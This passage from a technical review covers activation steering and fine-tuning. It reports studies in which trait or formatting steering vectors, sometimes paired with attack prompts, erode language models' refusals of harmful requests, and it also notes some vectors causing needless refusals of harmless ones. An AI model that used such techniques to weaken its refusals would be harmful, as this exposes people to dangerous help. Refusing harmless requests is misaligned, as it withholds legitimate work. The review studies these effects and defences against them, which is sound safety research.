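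COAST rescales each activation to length 1 and sets how closely the new activation x aligns with the steering direction d by fixing the value of dᵀx. Many activations meet this condition. If Σ weights all directions equally, the best one is the nearest to h, which a method called Slerp finds by rotating h straight towards d. Otherwise, COAST starts from Slerp's answer and moves in small steps through the activations that meet the condition to reduce the weighted distance.

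For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and Σ = diag(1, 100, 1), and require an alignment of 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which is a plain distance of 0.63 from h and has a collateral damage of 1.83. The point that minimizes collateral damage is about (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). It is slightly further from h, at 0.66, but its collateral damage is 0.43 because it leaves the heavily weighted second component almost unchanged.

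Nguyen and colleagues tested whether collateral damage predicts lost ability by running COAST and ordinary vector addition at various strengths on Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation between damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support for Σ than it looks, because damage rises and accuracy falls as strength increases. Any measure that grows with strength, including plain distance, could give a similar correlation.

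The comparison with Slerp is more informative because both methods target the same alignment and differ only in which distance they minimise. The team steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and averaged the results over a range of strengths.

| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
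| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

*All figures are percentages. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks of 100 questions each.*

Slerp and COAST nearly tied, so on these tests the shortest rotation was about as safe as the one chosen using Σ. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST may sometimes have overshot the best answer because its steps were too large. COAST was still up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary vector addition at the same success rate. Since Slerp came so close to COAST, most of that advantage probably comes from rotating the activation without changing its length, rather than from the weighting.

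### Steering compared with prompting

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including steering, prompting and fine-tuning, for making a model bring a given concept into its answers. They tested two Gemma 2 models on up to 500 concepts. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, learns vectors that imitate the effect of a prompt and applies them in every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. The eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 11% of their ranges on the smaller model and 12% on the larger.

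That is a higher concept score than prompting achieved, but with more side effects. To check that this result did not depend on weighting the eleven measures equally, the team tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both concept score and side effects. When the weightings concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

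The scores for individual methods allow some comparisons at similar levels of success.

| Method on Gemma 2 2B | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| HyperSteer (a separate network generates the vector) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR (one layer) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| A-PSR (every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
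| LoRA (compact fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

*Changes from the unsteered model on English prompts for 50 concepts. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and relevance measures whether the answer addresses the instruction.*

The simple prompt, HyperSteer and S-PSR were almost equally successful, but S-PSR reduced relevance about twice as much as the simple prompt did, and fluency far more. A-PSR, which intervenes in every layer, was more successful than S-PSR, which intervenes in only one, and it reduced both relevance and fluency less. Measured by number of layers, then, the smaller intervention did more harm. Yang and colleagues don't report the total length of the changes, so we don't know whether this also holds when interventions are measured by norm. The average-difference vector, which is built from contrasting examples, did worse than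 the tailored prompt in every column.

Side effects also depended on the input language. When the team repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish at the same strength, the average-difference vector raised the concept score by 0.31, almost the same as in English. But its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and its relevance loss from 0.27 to 0.61. An engineer who chose the lowest adequate strength in English would have underestimated these losses in the other languages by about half.

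The concept test probably favours prompting, since "mention this topic" is an easy instruction to write and chat models are trained heavily to follow instructions. Steering may compare better on behaviours that are hard to describe or that a model does not readily produce when asked. It also gives finer control over strength than prompting.

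## Whether mild steering weakens refusals

Chat models learn in training to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and other harms. A steering vector for an unrelated trait could weaken these refusals but leave the text fluent, so the usual checks on text quality would miss the change. Several teams looked for this effect by steering models towards a trait and measuring how often the models then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, a rate we call harmful compliance. They tested both plain requests and attack prompts, which are worded to get past a model's refusals.

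### An audit of six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They built average-difference vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy and self-awareness as a text model. They added each vector at one layer, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and used a judge model to classify the answers. In 99.8% of the test runs, fewer than 5% of answers were incomprehensible.

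In the paper's most striking example, the 14B Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a simple attack prompt to the steering raised compliance to 80%. The 42% is probably not typical, since most changes the paper reports on plain requests are below 15 percentage points. Li and Kasneci, who both worked on that paper, later tested self-awareness steering on the same model with a different judge. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), they report that compliance rose by 2.3 points at a multiplier of 1 and 8.1 points at 1.5.

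Attack prompts made the effect much larger. Across all traits and multipliers, steering changed the 14B model's harmful compliance by an average of 3.3 points on plain requests and by 20.6 and 15.6 points under two simple attacks. Across all six models, the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50.

A trait's effect on refusals was hard to predict from how harmless the trait sounded. Steering towards openness or sycophancy generally raised compliance with harmful requests, while steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. The hostility vector also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, and the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer, so some of the caution that steering removed was needless.

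Li and colleagues argue that lost ability can't explain the results, because general knowledge scores barely moved. That check looks unreliable because each of the four Qwen models has exactly the same score with and without steering on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Li and Kasneci found changes of up to 9.5 points on TriviaQA when they steered the 14B model.

### A formatting vector and the first words of a reply

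*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might plausibly deploy, one to reduce needless refusals and one to make a model answer in JSON, a structured data format, on three models with 400 harmful requests. The first vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate of compliance with plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. That isn't very surprising, because the vector is in effect a refusal vector with its sign reversed. But the team had chosen a strength at which the model answered ordinary questions about as well as it did without steering, so those answers would not have warned the developer.

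JSON is a better test because a data format has nothing to do with refusing. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5% on plain requests, and from 77% to 88.75% under an automated attack. On a second set of harmful requests, it lowered the three models' refusal rates by 2 to 15 points according to one judge model and by 3 to 5 points according to another. The two judges' estimates of the unsteered Llama 3's refusal rate were 25% and 86%, so small changes in these rates are weak evidence. Li and Kasneci found a similar effect with a vector for shorter answers, which raised Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance from 2.4% to 4.6% on plain requests, and from 24.5% to 32.5% on average when they included six kinds of attack.

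Xiong and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to changes in the first few words of a reply. A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and helps after opening with "Sure", so a vector that shifts only the opening can change the whole answer. To test this, they took harmful answers written by another model and measured the KL divergence between the original and steered models at each token. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens, then quickly settled at a lower level.

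This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Once an answer has begun to comply, the original model would also tend to continue it, so almost any loss of refusals would produce the same early peak. Steering only the first few tokens, or only the later ones, would test the explanation more directly.

The early peak shows how a serious change can occur even when the average KL is small. Raising harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5% requires a KL(steered‖original) of at least 0.85 nats on those requests. If all of that divergence occurs in the opening of a 200-token reply, the average is only about 0.004 nats per token.

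The team also argues that steering makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, 61% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under the compliance vector and 58% under the JSON vector. But by one judge's count, the compliance vector cut Llama 3's refusal rate by 56 points and the JSON vector by only 3, so the projection is evidently a poor measure of how much steering weakens refusals.

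### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict the damage?

Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Li and colleagues estimated this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, using the layer where the resulting direction controlled refusals best. They then measured the cosine similarity between each of their nine steering vectors and the refusal direction, and compared it with how quickly compliance with harmful requests rose as the steering multiplier increased.

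On plain requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models, so vectors that pointed away from refusal increased harmful compliance more. In the 14B model, a cosine lower by 0.1 was associated with about 2 extra points of harmful compliance per unit of multiplier on plain requests, and about 18 points under one of the attacks. The only clear exception was the 3B model under that attack, where the correlation was close to zero.

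If the overlap causes the damage, removing it should help. For a steering vector v and a refusal direction r̂ of length 1, the edited vector is

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v^{\top}\hat r)\,\hat r,$$

which has no overlap with r̂ at all. Yet this reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 11–25%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed.

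A strong correlation is compatible with such a weak fix. For example, two directions might control refusal, with every steering vector's component along the second four times its component along the first. The first component would then predict the damage perfectly, but removing it would eliminate only a fifth of the damage.

Ong and colleagues, whose cross-effect matrix covers refusal and 66 other behaviours, found that a vector's similarity to their refusal vector did not usefully predict its effect on refusal. If similarity mattered, more similar vectors should have made the model refuse more, giving a positive correlation. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on their three models, using 46 to 51 vectors for each. The 95% confidence intervals reach no higher than 0.19, which rules out the moderate positive correlation that a safety check would need.

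Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. On that model, the audit found a correlation of −0.96 between overlap and harmful compliance on plain requests. But the teams measured different things. Li and colleagues counted unsafe answers to clearly harmful requests. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused across six sets of prompts. Only one set, which contained no attacks, covered borderline harmful topics, so most prompts gave the model little reason to refuse.

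The two studies also built their refusal directions differently and steered at different layers (19 and 13 out of 28). Their steering strengths are hard to compare because the audit multiplied each vector by up to 1.5, while Ong and colleagues scaled theirs to the typical activation length and stopped where perplexity rose by more than 20%. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so overlap may well predict compliance with harmful requests but not general strictness.

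Even so, low overlap with the refusal direction doesn't make a vector safe, as the edited vectors in the audit show. Xiong and colleagues also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering in random directions weakened refusals. Overlap can hardly explain that result, because random directions have almost none.

### Removing a learned direction

Li and Kasneci also subtract one direction from the steering vector, but they learn which one to subtract. Their method, CAST, looks for the direction whose removal keeps refusal words likely in the first four tokens of replies to harmful requests. Removing it must also keep the output on prompts about the trait close in KL divergence to that of the original steered model, and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. CAST then rescales the edited vector to its original length.

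They tested it with vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at a multiplier of 1.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

*Harmful compliance in percent, averaged over the three traits, plain requests and six kinds of attack.*

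The edited vectors kept 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect on the three models, in the order of the table. They also worked against three kinds of attack that the team had not used in training. On Qwen2.5 7B, two vectors of equal length and roughly equal success differed by 19 points in harmful compliance. This is close to a proper test of the ranking question, and because the lengths were equal, length could not show which vector was safer.

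Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part, but the results are somewhat less clear. If CAST only removed a harmful part, compliance with harmful requests should return to the unsteered level, but on Qwen2.5 7B it fell well below that. The edited vector doesn't seem to simply push towards refusal either, because reversing it with a multiplier of −1 also left compliance below the unsteered level instead of raising it. In a test on Llama, dropping the constraint on harmless requests increased needless refusals by 13 points, and dropping both constraints increased them by 50.

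At a multiplier of 1.5, the edited corrigibility vector still raised Llama's harmful compliance by 12.5 points under one attack, compared with 47.2 for the original vector. Each vector also needs its own learned direction. Removing the average of the three learned directions from a sycophancy vector only reduced the rise in harmful compliance on Qwen2.5 7B from 10.6 points to 4.7. The original sycophancy vector had changed the sycophancy score by just 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so a vector that barely affects the trait it targets can still weaken refusals.

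Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler fix, building their compliance vector from a mixture of harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. Llama 3 8B complied with 5% of plain harmful requests with the new vector, compared with 36% with the old one and 4% without steering. Under the automated attack, the rates were 76% with the new vector, 93% with the old one and 73% without steering. With the new vector, the model still refused slightly fewer harmless requests than it did without steering.

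### Steering that leaves ordinary prompts alone

Null-space methods prevent side effects on chosen prompts by making the steering vector depend on the activation. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use this to make models refuse more attack prompts without disturbing ordinary answers. They replace the activation h with

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde\Delta P h,$$

where λ is the strength. P is a projection like AlphaEdit's, but it removes the directions of activations from harmless prompts. The team then fits the matrix Δ̃ so that harmful prompts receive a refusal vector.

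Suppose harmless prompts have activations along (1, 0) and harmful ones have (1, 1). P keeps only the second component, and Δ̃ multiplies the refusal vector by it. A harmful prompt gets the full vector, and an ordinary harmless prompt gets nothing however large λ is. But an unusual harmless prompt at (1, 0.2) gets a fifth of the refusal vector, and the effect grows with λ. The protection for harmless prompts therefore depends on how well the reference prompts cover what users ask.

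Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer induced refusals better than earlier steering methods across many attacks and largely preserved general abilities. It preserves the model's ordinary behaviour when someone adds refusals. Protecting refusals when someone adds a vector for openness or JSON output would require the reverse design, with a matrix that returns zero on harmful requests and that vector on everything else.

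### Is there a safe strength?

None of these studies found a strength below which refusals are unaffected. The most detailed evidence comes from Li and Kasneci, who tested their original vectors at three positive multipliers.

| Multiplier | Plain: Qwen 7B | Plain: Qwen 14B | Plain: Llama 8B | Worst attack: Qwen 7B | Worst attack: Qwen 14B | Worst attack: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 6.0 |
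| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 24.1 | 36.7 | 26.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 24.4 | 27.3 | 47.7 | 36.7 |

*Rise in harmful compliance in percentage points, averaged over the three traits. "Worst attack" is the largest rise among six kinds of attack.*

Reducing a vector's strength helped in every column, so the answer to the strength question is again "yes" for these vectors. On plain requests, Llama's harmful compliance grew much faster than the multiplier, which resembles the sharp drop in refusals that Peng and colleagues saw when they moved a model's weights far enough. But reversing a vector wasn't always safe, since at a multiplier of −1.5 the original vectors raised Llama's harmful compliance under attack by up to 23.6 points.

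At a multiplier of 0.5, no trait vector raised harmful compliance on plain requests by more than one point on any of the three models, and a change that small could be noise. Under attack, the corrigibility vector at the same multiplier raised the 14B model's harmful compliance by 22.9 points. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed this increase and judged the multiplier safe for all three models. Li and Kasneci measured the intended effects only at multipliers of 1 and −1, so it isn't clear how useful the vectors are at 0.5.

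## KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

A steering vector can be switched off, but fine-tuning changes the weights permanently. Training a model on arithmetic puzzles may also make it worse at following instructions, a loss of earlier abilities that researchers call forgetting. The minimality assumption for fine-tuning is that a model forgets less if it stays closer to the base model. *RL's Razor* tests this assumption and concludes that closeness should be measured by KL divergence.

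### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (RL). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers, usually written by people or by another model. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In this study, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

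The team trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model with seven billion weights to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

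A badly chosen learning rate can make either RL or supervised training seem more prone to forgetting than it is, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised training lost more of the old abilities as it learned more of the new one, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss. Supervised training on chemistry showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights.

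### Which measure of size predicts forgetting

Training hundreds of language models with RL would take too much compute, so the team looked for the cause in a much smaller network. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes. For digits, only parity counted, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The team then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothes. Because each digit has several correct answers, two networks can be equally accurate at very different distances from the base model.

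For each measure of size, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, altered model first (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Root of summed squares, outputs | 0.56 |
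| Root of summed squares, activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute values, activations | 0.52 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

*The two KL rows and the two output rows use digits, the new task.*

Some networks forgot little after a large change to their weights, and others forgot a lot after a small one. This is more evidence against the second premise, that measured size tracks change in behaviour, when size is measured by a weight norm. The Fisher-weighted score is surprisingly low. The team computed the Fisher matrix on clothes, the task the network was forgetting, so for small updates the measure should approximate the KL divergence on that task. The updates were probably too large for the approximation to hold.

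The number of changed weights was no better at predicting forgetting. Earlier work had found that RL changes only a small part of a network, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding, because the number format used in training could not register very small updates. When they switched to a more precise format, the model performed just as well but nearly every weight changed, so sparse updates do not explain RL's mild side effects.

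The link between KL and forgetting can't be fully explained by both growing during training, because weight and activation changes also grow and predicted forgetting much less well. The team also trained networks on two arbitrary sets of correct labels. At the same accuracy, networks trained on one set forgot more than those trained on the other, but forgetting followed the same curve against KL for both sets.

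The result is useful because the KL is measured on the new task, so nobody has to know in advance which abilities are at risk. For language models, however, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. The team attributes the unexplained variation, more than a quarter of the total, to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Training on the nearest correct answers

If KL really governs forgetting, it should be possible to reduce forgetting by choosing different correct answers. Write p for the base model's distribution over answers, S for the set of correct answers, and p(S) for the probability that the base model already answers correctly. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

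$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,S)\big) - \ln p(S).$$

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero when q equals p(·|S). The nearest perfectly accurate model therefore assigns zero probability to wrong answers and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the right ones.

Suppose the base network sees an even digit and gives each of the five even answers a probability of 16% and each odd answer 4%. The nearest correct distribution gives each even answer 20% and has a KL of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Labelling every even digit "0", as one of the team's supervised runs did, is just as accurate but has a KL of ln(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats.

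Shenfeld and colleagues used the nearest labels, which they called an oracle, for ordinary supervised training. The resulting networks forgot less than any others, including those trained with RL. In a second experiment, they trained a fresh network on answers from an RL-trained network, and it matched the RL network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Supervised training therefore does not have to cause heavy forgetting, because the amount of forgetting depends on which answers the model learns to give.

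The oracle experiment is some of the best evidence for a "yes" to the ranking question. Among ways of reaching the same accuracy, the smallest change did the least damage. But this was an easy case, because the network had first learned digits from labels that were random digits of the right parity. The oracle's labels were close to what the network already knew, so it had little to change.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

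The formula above also explains why RL tends to find nearby solutions. In rejection sampling, you sample answers from a model and discard the wrong ones. The remaining answers are distributed as p(·|S), the correct distribution nearest to that model. With a reward of 0 or 1, each RL step moves the model towards this distribution and then samples again. The team proves that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the correct solution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. One condition concerns the set of distributions the model can represent, and neural networks generally don't meet it, so for them the theorem only suggests a tendency towards nearby solutions. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better.

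RL also differs from supervised training in that it learns from wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, the team trained on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two were on-policy, training on the current model's own answers, and two used fixed answers. In each pair, only one method learned from wrong answers. At the same accuracy, both on-policy methods caused less forgetting and a smaller KL shift than the fixed-answer methods, so learning from wrong answers does not explain why RL forgets less.

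Training on correct answers sampled once from the base model can cause severe forgetting, even though those answers come from the correct distribution nearest to that model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. This takes less compute than RL, but when Qwen2.5 1.5B learned an arithmetic game called Countdown this way, it lost an average of 19.5 points on other tasks, compared with 0.9 for RL. Its KL from the base model was 896, compared with 35 for RL.

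Training on samples from a distribution close to the original model's therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to the original. The model saw at most five long answers to each question, so it probably learned those particular texts instead of the distribution that produced them. Sampling new answers from the current model before each pass removed most of the forgetting. RL caused about equally little forgetting with and without a KL penalty, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

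RL and supervised training can differ greatly in how much they make a model forget. Chen and colleagues also compared the models' chat answers with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of the comparisons before training, none after supervised training on Countdown with answers from a larger model, and 42.0% after RL.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, offer a simple theory of this gap. Suppose a model spends a share β of its probability on old behaviour and the rest on new behaviour, and the two don't overlap. Supervised training on new examples alone minimises

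$$D_{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\beta} + D_{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}}),$$

where q is the whole model and q_new is the part that handles the new behaviour. This KL compares the model with its training data, and the base model doesn't appear in it. The first term falls as β falls, so training always gains by removing old behaviour, even when the model has already learned the new behaviour perfectly. At β = 0.75, it can still gain 1.39 nats.

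For RL, they assume a target that includes the old behaviour and show that the model then keeps it. The more distinct the old and new behaviours are, the less the old one drifts. Because the old behaviour is already part of the target, this shows how RL can preserve it, but not that it always will. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to forget when the new target was far from anything the model already did. The theory also leaves out prompts. A real model can learn to answer chemistry questions differently without changing how it responds to a request for a poem, so it isn't forced to trade one behaviour for the other.

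### Where the correlation weakens

Chen and colleagues also checked whether forward KL on the new task predicts forgetting in their own models.

| New task and training method | Llama 1B: KL | Llama 1B: points lost | Qwen 1.5B: KL | Qwen 1.5B: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| Instructions, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
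| Instructions, RL | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| General knowledge, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge, RL | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown, larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown, RL | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

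*Points lost are averages over tasks other than the new one. "Own answers" are the base model's correct answers, sampled once.*

The correlation between KL and points lost is 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in points lost. For both models and all three tasks, RL had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* predicts. KL was much worse at ranking the two kinds of supervised training. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL forgot less.

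KL is even less reliable for comparing forgetting across tasks, so a KL limit that is safe for one task may not be safe for another. Qwen lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 when it trained on its own answers about general knowledge, but only 0.9 points at a KL of 34.9 when it learned Countdown through RL. Answer length may explain part of the difference, because KL adds up over tokens and some tasks need longer answers.

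In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied models that learn from documents, where there is often no reward for RL. They trained on synthetic news stories and on biomedical texts from the BioASQ dataset, then correlated KL per token on the training text with declines in instruction following and mathematics.

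| Model and lost skill | News | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following | +0.51 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | +0.50 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations on BioASQ are negative, which would mean that models further from the base forgot less. But each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none did. There was also less forgetting to predict on BioASQ. Ordinary fine-tuning on it left Llama's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.25%, while fine-tuning on the news stories cut it to 68.11%. These results don't confirm the link between KL and forgetting, but they are too weak to refute it.

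Penalising KL during supervised training gave equally mixed results. When Qwen2.5 3B learned the news stories, its mathematics score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty and only to 36.2% with it, but the model also learned less of the news with the penalty. Llama's instruction following declined slightly more with the penalty than without it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better predictor of which skills a model would lose. Companies first train a model on a huge amount of text and later teach it to follow instructions, reason and write code. The skills that improved most in this later stage declined most during fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98 in the four models. Measuring both the gain and the loss from the same score inflates the correlations a little. Still, the pattern also held in reverse. The later stage had lowered Qwen3 8B's score on a set of hard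 reasoning tasks from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on the news raised it back to 53.9%. A single KL figure can't show which skills a model will lose or recover.

### KL on the old task

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring KL on the wrong data. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they prove a limit on forgetting that uses the old task instead:

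$$|\text{change in old score}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{KL}},$$

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the number of tokens in an answer, and D̄_KL is the average KL per token on the old task's questions. The old model comes first in this KL and writes the text on which it is measured. The proof combines Pinsker's inequality with the sum over tokens, so the limit is useful only when the KL per token is very small. For a 200-token answer, an average of 0.01 nats per token already rules out nothing.

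KL on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. In the small network, the same few layers processed both digits and clothes, so a big change in its outputs for one was likely to disturb its outputs for the other. In a language model, it may be easier to change one behaviour without affecting another.

To test whether RL resists forgetting, Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the base models, because old skills may look robust if a model has already seen similar material many times.

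| Method, Qwen3-VL 4B | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO (a common RL method) | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the new task | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO (a newer RL method) | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO (the team's method) | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

*Averages over the five tasks, in percent.*

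RL caused less forgetting than supervised training but still caused a lot. Adding a KL penalty on the new task cut the loss in accuracy from 10.9 points to 6.5 in the 4B model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in a 2B model, although the team concludes that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes learning harder. In the 2B model, the penalty also lowered the accuracy measured just after learning, from 55.9% to 48.8%, so the final result was worse than without it. A model that learns less has less to forget, so only a comparison at equal accuracy could show whether the penalty itself reduces forgetting. These results also don't test *RL's Razor* directly, because Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their main experiments.

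GSPO and CPO are a fairer comparison because they learned the new tasks almost equally well. CPO identifies which weights moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them, on the assumption that the task depends on those weights. It ended 11 points ahead of GSPO, and its KL on the earlier tasks was much lower. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gained only 0.2 points. These results fit the idea that KL on earlier tasks matters, but two methods are too few to establish how well it predicts forgetting.

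The bound also rules out a large loss on the old task only when the KL there is small. A large KL doesn't imply a large loss, because it may come from harmless rewording. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on science questions with supervised examples and then continued with RL. The RL model kept more of its old abilities than the supervised one, even though its KL from the base model on the old tasks was larger.

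They suggest that RL preserves the model's internal circuits, the sets of components that work together to produce an answer. They looked for circuits among the attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of the heads in the base model's circuit, compared with 52% for the supervised model. But these circuits are large, and random sets of the same sizes would have included about 51% and 46%. They also identified the circuits using chemistry questions from the new task, so the overlap doesn't show that the parts responsible for old skills survived. All of these results come from one base model.

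### Forgetting within one task

Forgetting can also happen within a single task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that models can lose the ability to answer questions they solved earlier in the same RL run, even though the set of questions never changes. During RL, the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Once it always answers a question correctly, that question stops contributing to training, and training on other questions can undo what the model learned.

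To isolate this effect, the team saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for supervised training, in their original order for one copy of the model and shuffled for another. For each question, they compared the model's final success rate with the best it had reached during training. The average gap was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and subject. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the gap was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. The shuffled model also finished with a higher success rate, 57.0% against 53.2%.

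The two models learned from the same answers, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent forgetting. The original order produced larger peak gains in all six settings and finished ahead in two. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced forgetting, both in this experiment and in RL itself. A rising average score or a KL averaged over every question in the task can hide these losses.

### Which KL to measure

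Someone who wants to protect particular abilities should measure KL(old ‖ new) on the old model's responses to prompts that use those abilities. A small enough value guarantees that little has been lost on those prompts, but a large value may or may not mean harm, and only testing the abilities themselves can show which. Nobody can list everything a model does, but the skills it learned late in training are a sensible place to start.

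KL on the new task is easier to measure than KL on the old tasks, but it guarantees much less. It is most useful for comparing training methods that reach equal success on the same task, and it has been better at separating RL from supervised training than at ranking supervised runs. The direction of the KL seems to matter less than the choice of data, since forward and reverse KL predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network. None of these teams has compared KL on the old and new tasks as predictors in the same set of language models. That comparison would show how much we miss by measuring KL only on the new task.

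## KL penalties when the reward is wrong

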